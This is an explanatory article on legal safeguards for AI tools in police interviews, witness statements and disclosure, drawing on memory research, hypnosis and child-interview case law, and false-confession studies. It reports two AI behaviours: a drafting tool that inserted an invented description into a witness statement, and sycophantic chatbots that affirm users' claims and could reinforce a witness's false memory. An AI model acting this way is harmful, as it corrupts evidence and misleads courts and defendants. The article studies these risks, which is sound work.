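# Procedural safeguards for AI in police interviews, victim intake and legal discovery

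## How do courts test testimony, and where does AI enter?

Procedural safeguards are rules for how police and lawyers collect accounts of an event and how courts check those accounts before relying on them. They support fact-finding from the first report to the verdict. Examples include a duty to record interviews and a limit on suggestive questions. Most safeguards date from a time when one person asked the questions, another answered, and somebody wrote the answers down.

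Software now does parts of that work. In England and Wales, police forces have begun trying tools that transcribe interviews and draft witness statements. According to Milne and May, two researchers who study police interviewing, the British government launched a national AI centre for policing in June 2026 to speed up adoption across all 43 forces. How well the older rules work depends a good deal on the stage of a case at which the software is used.

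### One robbery, from the call to the verdict

Suppose a man pushes a woman to the ground on a dark street, takes her bag and runs. She calls the emergency number and first describes the crime in answer to the call handler's questions. An officer arrives and asks for an initial account, the short version of events that police need before any full interview. AI could question her as early as this intake. Milne and May describe chatbots that could conduct initial interviews at scale and free officers from the task.

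A full interview follows. Even if an officer conducts it, software can suggest questions, prompt the officer to keep them open-ended, and transcribe or translate the answers. If the police have a suspect, they may then ask the woman to pick him out of a lineup. If not, they may search hours of street-camera footage for, say, a person on a bicycle.

After the interview, an officer usually writes a statement based on it, and the witness signs it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen tasks that police forces in England and Wales could give to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind most chatbots, within five years. One is to turn an interview transcript into a chronological statement on the standard form, the MG11. Another is to list the "points to prove", the elements of the offence, that a statement does not yet cover. Besides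 helping with clerical work, this list gives an officer a reason to go back to the witness and ask for what is missing.

The charging decision comes next. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) makes it in serious cases such as robbery. The CPS considers whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether prosecution is in the public interest. The prosecutor works partly from a police case summary, the MG5, which an LLM could also draft. In the United States, a prosecutor brings the charge, usually through a grand jury in federal felony cases.

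Before trial, each side must give the other certain relevant material. This duty is called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England and Wales. When the material includes thousands of messages or files, lawyers may use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which they mark a sample of documents as relevant or not and software sorts the rest based on those marks. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) treats TAR as an ordinary part of electronic disclosure in England and Wales.

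The woman then waits for the trial. For defendants who went before a jury in late 2025, the median time from the case's arrival at the Crown Court to its first main hearing was 48.9 weeks, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). By then she will probably need to reread her statement, and she may well ask a chatbot what to expect in the witness box. At trial she gives her evidence aloud, and the defence lawyer, who has her earlier accounts, questions her.

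AI can therefore be used in her case to ask questions, write up her answers, help her prepare, and search records. A system that questions her or helps her prepare can change what she remembers. A system that writes up her answers can introduce errors into the record without affecting her memory, but if she later refreshes her memory from a faulty statement, she may come to remember the errors as fact. A search tool changes neither her memory nor the record of her answers, but it determines which other evidence people see.

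The output of one role can also become the input to another. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, describe sequences in which one tool transcribes a recording and the next summarises the transcript. A wrongly transcribed word can then carry over into the statement and into the summary that the prosecutor reads. Calder and colleagues add that nobody may be able to tell afterwards where such a chain ran, especially if it crossed organisations.

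### The tests that evidence has to pass

Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all. Weight is how much the evidence counts once admitted. In a jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jurors decide the weight, so the judge may admit a blurred photograph that the jurors then find unpersuasive. Magistrates' courts in England and Wales have no jury, so the magistrates decide both. If they exclude a document, they have already seen it and must try to disregard it.

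Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts restrict it because the other side could not question the speaker when the speaker made it. If prosecutors offered the woman's written statement in place of her testimony, it would be hearsay, and they would need an exception.

American federal courts are widening one route around that restriction. Under the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A), an earlier statement that contradicted a witness's testimony could serve as proof only if she had made it under penalty of perjury, at a hearing or in a deposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called this exemption "very limited". Lawyers could use any other contradictory statement only to attack her credibility. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removes the perjury and proceeding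 requirements from 1 December 2026. The witness must still testify and face questions about the earlier statement. England and Wales made a similar change in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. If the woman tells the jury that she saw no knife, but her first statement mentions one, the jury may take the first statement as proof of the knife. If drafting software added the knife, the lawyers will have to argue about whether the statement was hers.

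In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness and may use leading questions, which suggest the answer. The method is good at exposing lies and contradictions. It is much less effective with an honest witness who has a false memory, because she believes what she says and sounds sincere. Software cannot take the witness stand, so an expert has to explain it. Calder and colleagues find no agreement on who that expert would be or how much of a tool's inner workings the expert would have to describe.

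To authenticate an item, the party offering it must give the court enough reason to find that it is what the party claims, such as the recording of a particular emergency call. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets this standard in US federal courts. Meeting this modest requirement does not show that the account in the recording is true.

Expert witnesses face a stricter test than eyewitnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably. Courts in England and Wales also look for a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. An eyewitness does not have to meet this test, even if she saw the crime in poor conditions, because she is not testifying as an expert.

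Finally, judges can exclude evidence that would be unfair to use. In England and Wales, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) allows a court to refuse prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair, and the judge may consider how the police obtained it. Under Federal Rule 403 in the United States, judges look mainly at the effect on the jury. They may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jurors, substantially outweighs its value as proof.

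### Memory as reconstruction

By the time a judge applies any of these tests, the witness has told her story several times, and the retelling may have changed it. People reconstruct an event when they remember it, and they may include information they learned afterwards.

The best-known demonstration is *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974). Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and, after each film, asked how fast the cars were going at impact. The question described the impact with a different verb for each of five groups of nine students. The average estimate rose with the violence of the verb: 31.8 mph for "contacted", 34.0 for "hit", 38.1 for "bumped", 39.3 for "collided" and 40.8 for "smashed".

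The verb affected the students' speed estimates more than the actual speed did. Four of the films showed staged crashes, one at 20 mph, one at 30 and two at 40, and the students' average estimate for each fell between 36 and 40 mph.

The verb may have changed the students' speed estimates without changing their memory of the crash, since a student wavering between 30 and 40 could take it as a hint about which number to write. To check, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty answered the speed question with "smashed", fifty answered it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, all of them answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, against seven in the "hit" group and six in the group without a speed question.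 The gap was smaller, but still present, among students who had given similar speed estimates. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they hear later merge into one memory, and that people then cannot tell which detail came from which source.

The witnesses here were students with nothing at stake, and 34 of the 50 in the "smashed" group correctly remembered no glass. Six people in the group that was not asked about speed falsely remembered glass, so some errors occur without a leading question. Yes-or-no answers also cannot fully distinguish a changed memory from a reasonable guess. But there is evidence beyond this experiment. Psychologists use the term "misinformation effect" for a change in memory caused by wrong information received after the event, and Milne and May rank it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Leading questions, news coverage and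 conversations with other witnesses can all cause it.

By the time the woman calls for help, no one can change some of the influences on her memory, such as the street lighting, her distance from the robber and how long she saw his face. Psychologists call these estimator variables, because a court can only estimate how much they matter. Safeguards work on system variables, which are the influences that the justice system controls, such as the wording of a question or what an officer tells her after she picks someone from a lineup. If a police force installs a chatbot to take first accounts, the chatbot's instructions and the way it responds to answers are also system variables, and the force is responsible for them.

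### How an LLM produces an answer

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. They also train it on people's ratings of its answers. To answer a prompt (the user's question or instruction), the model calculates which words or parts of words are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer.

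A hallucination is content from an AI system that is false or absent from its source material. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors to two causes. First, some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Second, the usual tests reward guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

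Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid errors, but it would be of little use. Tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinate, though less.

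A model's training text doesn't contain the details of a particular robbery, so the model has only the interview transcript to draw on for them. Where the transcript lacks a detail, the model can add one that is typical of witness statements. Calder and colleagues describe a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary in which a tool that drafts statements added the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", though nobody in the interview had described the woman. A similar addition about a robber could implicate the wrong man. A tired reader could miss such an ordinary detail, and without a recording, catching it depends on the memories of the people who were in the room.

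Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or build on what the user says. Researchers' measures of it include agreement with false claims and failure to question how a user frames a situation (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were in the right, and people trusted the sycophantic models more. Whether participants believed that a reply came from an AI or a person made no significant difference, which suggests that labeling AI replies may not solve the problem.

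Those participants were discussing personal conflicts, so the experiments do not measure memory for a crime, but the same concern applies to witnesses. A witness who says she thinks the man had a knife needs a neutral request to describe what she saw. A sycophantic system might instead tell her how terrifying the knife must have been, treating her tentative guess as fact. Milne and May report less accurate recall after such exchanges in their ongoing research. Sycophancy probably comes partly from training, since the people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

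### Why early errors matter most

Most convictions never involve a trial. In fiscal year 2025, 97.7% of the federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* ended in a guilty plea, as did 94.6% of the robbery cases (1,182 of 1,249). These figures exclude state courts, which handle most American robberies.

England and Wales look similar. The CPS's *Casework statistics* for 2025–26 record 55,889 guilty pleas in the Crown Court and 5,360 convictions after trial, so about 91% of convictions there came from pleas. In the magistrates' courts, guilty pleas outnumbered convictions after trial by about twenty to one. The Ministry of Justice gives a lower Crown Court plea rate, 61% in late 2025, because its total includes everyone who entered a plea, even if a jury acquitted them or prosecutors dropped the case. By its count, jury trials after a not-guilty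 plea made up only 3% of the trial cases completed in the Crown Court and magistrates' courts combined.

When a case ends in a guilty plea, nobody cross-examines the complainant. The prosecutor uses her written statement to decide on the charge, and the defence lawyer uses it to advise the client on whether to fight. An invented detail in the statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge. It can also cause a sound case to fail if the defence finds the error and uses it to discredit her. The detail can still matter after the plea, because the prosecutor may rely on the police summary when describing the offence to the sentencing judge. In England and Wales, a defendant who pleads guilty to robbery can dispute an invented detail, such as a knife he never had, and the judge may hear evidence on that point alone. If he loses, he normally loses part of the sentence reduction he earned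 by pleading guilty.

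## How did the law respond when questioning altered a witness's memory?

A recording of the interview can expose a detail that a drafting tool invented. Courts have a harder problem when the questioning has changed the witness's memory. American courts faced this problem in the late twentieth century with adults whom police had sent to hypnotists and with young children in sexual abuse cases.

### Hypnosis on six conditions

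Early American courts refused to hear memories that a witness had recovered under hypnosis. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's 2006 review of the history in *State of New Jersey v. Clarence M. Moore*, that changed in 1968, when a Maryland court let a hypnotised witness testify and left the jury to judge the witness's credibility. Other courts followed, and some compared hypnosis to rereading a document to refresh one's memory.

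In June 1978 someone stabbed Jane Sell repeatedly as she slept in her New Jersey apartment. She could not or would not describe the attacker, and the police suspected her husband, David Sell, and her former husband, Paul Hurd. Three weeks later two officers took her to a psychiatrist in New York and stayed in the room while he hypnotised her. She began to relive the attack and cry. A detective asked whether she knew the man, whether it was David, and then whether it was Paul, and she said yes to Paul. Once awake, she doubted her answer. The psychiatrist and the detective told her that without an identification Hurd would be free to attack again, and that her silence cast suspicion on her husband. Six days later she gave the police a statement naming Hurd.

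Writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court, Pashman (1981), in *State v. Hurd*, declined to ban testimony from hypnotised witnesses. Ordinary witnesses make mistakes too, the court reasoned, so it was enough if the hypnosis was reasonably likely to produce recall as accurate as normal memory. To judge that, the court adopted six conditions proposed by Martin Orne, an expert witness for the defence:

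1. A psychiatrist or psychologist experienced in hypnosis conducts the session.
2. That person is independent of the police, the prosecution and the defence.
3. There is a record of everything that the police or lawyers tell the hypnotist beforehand.
4. Before the hypnosis, the hypnotist takes a detailed account of what the witness already remembers, without adding anything to it.
5. The hypnotist records all contact with the witness, on video if possible.
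6. Nobody else is in the room at any stage, including the interviews before and after.

The side offering the testimony had to prove that it was reliable by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Sell's session did not meet the conditions, so the court excluded her identification. In *State v. Fertig* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court applied the conditions even to sessions in which the state played no part.

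A judge who has the witness's account from before hypnosis and a full recording of the session can see whether a new detail came from the hypnotist. But if the witness imagines a detail without any prompting, the judge cannot tell from the recording where it came from.

### California's ban and its limits

In *People v. Shirley* (1982), the California Supreme Court found that hypnosis failed the state's test for new scientific techniques because scientists did not generally accept it as a reliable way to restore memory. Police hypnotists believed that the brain stores every experience like a videotape and that hypnosis replays it. The court reviewed the research, including work by Loftus, and found that most scientists in the field rejected this belief. A hypnotised person wants to please the hypnotist and picks up unintended cues. She also fills gaps with imagined material, which psychologists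 call confabulation, and becomes surer of her story. Without independent evidence, neither she nor an expert can then separate the real memories from the invented ones.

The court therefore barred hypnotised witnesses from testifying about the events, even about what they had told the police before the session. It exempted defendants and let the police keep using hypnosis to find leads they could check, such as a licence plate number.

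California's legislature soon narrowed the ban. *People v. Guerra* (1984) notes that a statute in force from January 1985 let witnesses testify, subject to safeguards, to what they had recalled and related before hypnosis. The California Supreme Court made the same distinction in *People v. Hayes* (1989). It reversed a man's convictions because the surviving victim had identified him after being hypnotized, but allowed her to testify at a retrial about what she had remembered before hypnosis.

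Vickie Rock's case showed how a blanket ban could hurt a defendant. She shot her husband during a fight in Arkansas in 1983 and could not remember exactly how. After two hypnosis sessions with a neuropsychologist, she recalled that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when her husband grabbed her arm. A gun expert then found a defect that could make the gun fire when hit or dropped. The trial judge still limited her testimony to what she had said before hypnosis, which the neuropsychologist's notes recorded only sketchily, and the jury convicted her of manslaughter.

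In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that Arkansas could not exclude all of a defendant's testimony after hypnosis without considering whether it was reliable in her case. The majority accepted that conditions like Orne's control open suggestion but not a person's tendency to confabulate, and relied instead on corroboration, expert evidence and cross-examination. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that the majority had conceded that hypnosis makes cross-examination harder. The ruling rests on a defendant's constitutional right to testify. The majority expressed no opinion on other hypnotized witnesses, so states could still exclude their testimony.

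### New Jersey changes its mind

New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that testimony refreshed by hypnosis was generally inadmissible in criminal trials. The case began in 1986, when a man broke into the home of a woman the court called M.A. and sexually assaulted her in the dark. Before being hypnotised, she told a psychologist that she had seen his face only once, that nothing about it had caught her attention, and that without her contact lenses anything a couple of feet away was a blur. The psychologist told her under hypnosis that she would remember the face "crystal clear". A few days later she picked Clarence Moore from a set of photographs, and at his trial in 1987 she had no doubt. When a lawyer reminded her what she had said about her eyesight, she replied that it had been accurate before she was hypnotised.

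The trial judge had ruled that the hypnosis session met the *Hurd* conditions, and the jury convicted Moore. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 2001, mainly because of the prosecutor's misconduct. When the state sought to try Moore again, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that M.A. could not testify and stopped applying the conditions to any witness except a defendant. The justices gave heavy weight to Orne's change of mind. He had written in 1984 that his conditions could not stop people from mixing distorted memories with real ones or from trusting those memories too much. The state's expert replied that ordinary memory has the same faults but agreed that hypnosis tends to raise confidence without much improving accuracy.

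The court counted 26 states that then had some form of rule excluding the testimony. Six states admitted it if listed conditions were met, nine let judges weigh all the circumstances of each case, and four left the matter to the jury.

Texas later moved towards exclusion. The Texas Code of Criminal Procedure's *Statements Obtained by Investigative Hypnosis* (2023) bars prosecutors from using a statement against a defendant if it came from a hypnosis session that the police held to investigate the offence. Prosecutors can still use physical evidence and other witnesses that independently corroborate the crime. *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate's hypnosis appeal* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Charles Flores, who was convicted under the older practice, lost an appeal in which he argued that a witness against him had changed her recollection after an investigator hypnotised her.

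### The nursery school interviews

In April 1985 a nurse took a four-year-old boy's temperature rectally, and he said that his teacher did the same at nap time. The teacher, Kelly Michaels, worked at a nursery school in Maplewood, New Jersey. Investigators then interviewed dozens of her pupils, aged three to five. In 1988 a jury convicted her on 115 counts, most of them for sexual offences, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison. The case was one of several American prosecutions of nursery and day-care staff in the 1980s and 1990s that depended on what very young children told investigators.

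*State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (Handler, 1994) describes accusations obtained by investigators who had no training in interviewing young children and who left about half of the earliest interviews unrecorded. Of the 34 children whose interviews were transcribed, 29 were asked questions that suggested sexual acts had taken place. Investigators told 17 that other children had already reported bad things about Michaels, and 15 that she was in jail because of what she had done. They showed some children the handcuffs from her arrest and gave toy police badges to those who cooperated. They also praised accusations and showed disapproval of denials, which is a strong form of confirming feedback, the signal to a witness that an answer was right. None of the children described sexual abuse when simply asked what they remembered.

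Repeating a question does harm even if its wording is neutral. Handler, citing research by Poole and White, explains that a child who has answered and immediately hears the question again tends to assume that the first answer was wrong or displeased the adult. Some of the Maplewood children faced repeated questioning over almost two years.

Such cases prompted a great deal of research. In their *Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994), a group of social scientists told the court that studies of children's suggestibility had multiplied over the previous decade. Some showed how much young children remember well, while a growing number showed how badly certain interview methods could distort their reports. Handler therefore declined to rule that children as a class are less reliable than adults, and the court asked only whether these particular interviews could have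 distorted what these children remembered.

### Taint hearings

The New Jersey court introduced the taint hearing, a pretrial hearing on whether suggestive questioning has made a witness's account unreliable. The court modeled it on the hearings that judges already held on eyewitness identifications.

The defendant must first produce "some evidence" that the child's statements resulted from suggestive or coercive questioning. This is a low bar, but a defendant cannot get a hearing just by asking for one. The prosecution must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the child's account is still reliable enough to outweigh the effect of the bad interviews. Prosecutors can point, for instance, to physical evidence or to details that the child volunteered. If they fail, the judge excludes the child's earlier statements and the testimony based on them. If they succeed, the jury hears the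 child and decides how much weight to give the evidence. Experts may explain to the jury what suggestive questions can do, but may not say whether they believe the child.

Handler called the prosecution's task in this case "formidable", and prosecutors never retried Michaels. New Jersey judges still hold the hearings, but defendants do not always win them. New Jersey Courts describes a later case in which the trial judge admitted a child's recorded interview after finding that the detective had used none of the methods condemned in *Michaels*.

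Courts in many other states declined to follow *Michaels*. They already held competency hearings, at which a judge checks that a child can remember events and understands the duty to tell the truth. In their view, suggestive questioning affected the child's credibility, which was for the jury to decide. A commentary on *People v. Michael M*, a New York case in which the judge did rely on *Michaels*, likewise argues that a criminal trial already has safeguards for testing a child's truthfulness. In 2003, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took a middle course, letting judges consider taint as part of the competency hearing, where the defence has to show that the child is not competent to testify.

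The objection is reasonable for an interview with one or two leading questions, since the defence lawyer can show the jury the transcript. It is much weaker in a case like Maplewood. A child who has come to believe an accusation will seem truthful, as Handler pointed out, and will pass an ordinary competency test. If nobody recorded the first interviews, the lawyer has nothing to show the jury.

### Interview methods that reduce the damage

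Courts can only exclude an account that questioning has already damaged, but psychologists have tried to prevent the damage. For children, the best-known result is the interview protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes its phases. The interviewer begins with introductions and ground rules, such as permission to say "I don't know", and builds rapport. The child then gives a practice narrative about a neutral event, such as a birthday party, to get used to giving long answers. After that, the interviewer turns to the suspected offence and ends with a short closing phase.

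The protocol ranks questions by how much of the answer comes from the child. Suppose that a girl has said a man took her to a garage:

| Type of question | Example | Advice to interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | Use as much as possible |
| Cued invitation | "You said he took you to a garage. Tell me more about that." | Use often, repeating only what the child has said |
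| Directive question | "When did he take you there?" | Use if open questions have not produced the detail |
| Option-posing question | "Was the door open or shut?" | Use rarely, because the child may guess |
| Suggestive question | "He locked the door, didn't he?" | Avoid |

Sun and colleagues tested the ranking on 78 children aged six to eight, who watched a film of behaviour that someone could mistake for abuse. Recommended questions drew out more correct information than the others, whether an untrained adult or a chatbot had worded them. The children were describing a short film rather than a frightening experience of their own, so the result may not fully apply to abuse cases.

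Getting interviewers to keep to the protocol is harder. Even experienced interviewers ask too few open questions and switch to narrower ones too early. Sun and colleagues cite work by Lamb and others in which combining the protocol with extensive feedback greatly improved interviews, but the gains could fade quickly once the feedback stopped. Interviewers also rarely find out whether a child's answer was true, so they may never learn that one of their questions produced a false answer.

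For adults, Geiselman and colleagues developed the cognitive interview, which aims to do what police had hoped hypnosis would do. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) lists its four original techniques. Before a robbery victim gives her account, an officer would ask her to picture the street again, including the weather and how she felt. He would tell her to report everything, even details that seem trivial. Later he might ask her to recount the events in a different order, such as backwards from the robber's escape, and to describe the scene from another position, such as that of someone across the road. This last technique may lead her to guess. Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on rapport and communication.

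The cognitive interview increases the number of correct details while accuracy stays high, according to the research that Gomes and colleagues review. Accuracy here means the share of reported details that are correct, so a longer account can contain more errors at the same accuracy. If an ordinary interview produced 40 details and a cognitive interview produced 60, both at 90% accuracy, the cognitive interview would give the police 18 more correct details and two more wrong ones. Experiments tend to find a small rise in errors alongside a much larger gain in correct details. That is worthwhile for an investigator looking for leads, but a court still needs to check any single detail on which the case depends.

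Police often lack the time for a full cognitive interview soon after a crime, so Gabbert and colleagues designed the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses fill in alone. Gomes and colleagues tested a digital version on 93 Portuguese students who had watched a three-minute film of two men hiding a body. A third typed their answers, a third spoke them, and a third gave no initial account. Four days later, everyone read a news report containing eight false details. After another three days, both groups that had used the interview remembered more than the group that had not, but they resisted the false details no better. Some earlier studies did find that an early account protected witnesses against false information, especially when it came from a written report rather than another person. Because an early account may not protect a witness's memory from later suggestion, it is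 valuable mainly for preserving detail and giving investigators something to compare with later versions.

### The errors that each legal model risks

Some courts admit testimony from an altered memory and rely on cross-examination to expose errors. This excludes no true testimony, but it risks convictions based on sincere false memories. The jury believed M.A. even though she had flatly contradicted her earlier statements. Jurors may also trust the method that changed the memory. In a 1999 survey cited by the New Jersey Supreme Court, 88% of respondents agreed to some extent that hypnosis helps people remember accurately what they otherwise could not. Most defendants plead guilty, and then there is no cross-examination.

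Exclusion prevents those convictions, but it also keeps out some true accounts. The state admitted that it had no viable case against Moore without M.A.'s testimony after hypnosis, so if he was guilty, the rule protected him. Excluding defence evidence can help to convict an innocent person, which was the danger in Rock's case. These harms are bearable for hypnosis because police can stop using it. But police still have to question children, and a child's account is often the only evidence of abuse. Excluding the testimony of every child who had heard a leading question would end many sound prosecutions.

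Admitting testimony on conditions preserves more of the good evidence and gives police a reason to interview properly. But judges may mistake compliance for accuracy, or find compliance where there was none, as happened at Moore's first trial. Hearings also take time, and judges may reach different results on similar facts. Alaska's Supreme Court rejected case-by-case review of hypnosis partly because judges would have to become experts in it. Conditions work best against influences that a recording can capture, such as a leading question or a reward for the right answer. They do little about details that witnesses imagine for themselves, so Orne gave up on conditions for hypnosis. For the same reason, conditions make more sense for interviews with children.

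California's revised rule excludes what a witness remembered after hypnosis but admits, under certain conditions, what she said before it. Applying the rule requires a reliable record of the earlier account. Courts would need a similar record, made before the chatbot conversation, to apply such a rule to a witness who had discussed the crime with a chatbot.

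## Why are interviews with suspects recorded, and could a chatbot lawfully conduct one?

Police questioning can lead an innocent person to confess, and jurors find a confession hard to disregard even if they think the police coerced it. England and Wales and most American states therefore require police to record at least some interviews with suspects. These requirements, like most rules on questioning suspects, were written on the assumption that an officer asks the questions.

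### How innocent people come to confess

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of false confession. Some people come forward unprompted, often to protect the real offender. Others know they are innocent but give in to end the interrogation. A few come to believe they are guilty. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. Police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. He began to doubt himself and hours later described slashing her throat. A jury convicted him, but he was later cleared.

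Many American detectives trained in the Reid technique, an accusatory method that John Reid developed in the 1940s. The investigator first judges whether the suspect is lying, partly from signs such as slouching or looking away. On average, people detect lies with 54% accuracy, little better than chance, and training does not significantly improve that. An investigator who decides the suspect is lying then accuses him, rejects his denials and suggests excuses that make the crime sound forgivable.

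Isolation adds to the pressure. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours. Drizin and Leo collected 125 proven false confessions, and in the 47 cases where the length of the interrogation was known, it averaged 16.3 hours, including breaks. After that long, a tired suspect may care more about going home than about a trial months away.

American police may also lie about the evidence. A detective told 17-year-old Marty Tankleff that his father had woken in hospital and named him as the attacker, when the father had never woken. Tankleff confessed, and it took him 18 years to clear his name. In an experiment by Kassin and Kiechel, a researcher falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. 48% signed a confession when there was no witness, and 94% did when another person claimed to have seen them press it. Critics fairly object to the percentages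 because students in a staged exercise risk far less than a murder suspect does, but false evidence also appears repeatedly in proven cases of false confession.

Jurors find a confession especially convincing if it contains details that only the offender should know. Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, examined 66 false confessions in cases that DNA testing later overturned and found accurate, unpublished facts about the crime in 62. Officers can reveal such facts, often without noticing, by asking a leading question or showing a photograph of the scene. James Trainum, a retired detective, watched an old recording of an interrogation and discovered that he had fed a suspect the details in her false confession.

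Nobody knows what share of confessions are false, because the databases include only proven errors. Of the more than 3,600 people in the American National Registry of Exonerations, 13% had confessed, as had 23% of those in homicide cases. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke counts 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, more than 100 of which involved false confessions. The registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists false confessions in 22 of the 147 exonerations in 2024, or 15%.

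The registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025 by early April 2026, according to Levy (2026), in *April 14*, and that total will rise as it learns of more. In 1988 and 1989, courts convicted six Chicago men over one killing in a case with coerced false confessions, according to the registry's account, quoted by Levy (2026) in *April 29; National Registry*. DNA on the murder weapons matched none of the men.

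### The duty to record

In England, the reforms began with a false confession case. In 1972 London police obtained confessions from three boys, aged 14 to 18, after a fire at the home of Maxwell Confait, who had been murdered. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions three years later. A public inquiry and a royal commission followed, and then the Police and Criminal Evidence Act (PACE), which took effect in January 1986. Its codes of practice require police to tell detained suspects their rights, to allow them eight hours' continuous rest in any 24, and to record interviews, which officers resisted at first.

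In the United States, state courts required police to record interviews before the federal government adopted a similar policy. In *Stephan v. State* (1985), officers had a working recorder in the room but switched it on for only part of the questioning. The Alaska Supreme Court held that an unexcused failure to record violates the state constitution. Minnesota's Supreme Court imposed a similar duty in *State v. Scales* (1994), relying on its power to supervise the state's courts. In 2014, the US Justice Department adopted a policy that presumes interviews will be recorded when people are in federal custody between arrest and their first court appearance.

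*Jurisdictions that Record Police Interrogations* (Garrett, 2024) counts 30 states that require police to record interrogations, plus the District of Columbia and federal agencies. Some states require recording for every crime, others only for homicides or listed felonies. Many excuse a failure to record if the equipment broke, the situation was urgent or the suspect made a spontaneous statement. Hawaii was already among the 30 because its police had recording policies, but in 2025 its Supreme Court made recording a constitutional duty. That made it the ninth state to require recording for all suspected crimes, according to Bolts' *Hawaii Supreme Court Expands Rights of Defendants, and Once Again Rebukes SCOTUS*.

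In the Hawaii case, a detective questioned Charles Zuffante alone and made no recording, claiming that the camera in the room was not working. The detective took no notes and wrote his report a week later. At trial he testified that Zuffante had admitted owning all the methamphetamine in his girlfriend's car. Zuffante called out, "That's a lie." The jury convicted him, and he received a 20-year sentence. Writing for the court in *State of Hawaiʻi vs. Charles Zuffante*, Eddins (2025) explains that Zuffante had no real choice about testifying, because otherwise nobody would have contradicted the detective. The court threw out the conviction.

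The consequences of failing to record differ widely:

| Jurisdiction | What police must record | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Interviews under caution, in custody or not, with limited exceptions | The judge may exclude the interview |
| Alaska | Custodial interrogation in a place of detention | The judge excludes the statement unless there was a good excuse |
| Minnesota | Custodial interrogation, always in a place of detention and elsewhere if feasible | The judge excludes the statement if the breach was substantial |
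| US federal agencies | Statements in custody before the first court appearance, as a presumption | The defendant has no remedy under the policy |
| Hawaii | Custodial interrogation, always in a station and elsewhere if feasible | The judge excludes the statement |

Schwartzberg, in *Hawaii Supreme Court Announces State Constitution Requires Law Enforcement to Record All*, adds that Hawaii's prosecutors may still use other evidence that police found through an unrecorded statement. Massachusetts does not require recording, but if the defence asks, judges must tell jurors to treat an unrecorded confession with great caution. The New Hampshire bill *HB1236* (2026) would make unrecorded statements presumptively inadmissible unless police could justify the lack of a recording.

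### What recording changed

Officers hold back somewhat when they know they are on camera. In a field experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 61 police investigators questioned mock suspects, and researchers told only half of the investigators about the camera. Those who knew were less likely to play down the seriousness of the crime, and their suspects thought these investigators were trying less hard to get a confession.

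Recordings are also more accurate than officers' reports. In a second experiment, officers who had questioned innocent mock suspects often left the pressure tactics they had used out of their written reports. People who read a report were more likely to judge the suspect guilty than people who read a transcript. When researchers worked with a small city police department on 122 real cases, none of the suspects who knew about the camera refused to continue, although police had worried that a camera would stop suspects from talking.

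Recording exposed poor interviewing, but officers needed training to correct it. John Baldwin studied more than 600 interviews in England and Wales for the Home Office and published his findings in 1992, when recording was already routine. Milne and May recount that he found officers routinely assuming guilt and looking for confirmation.

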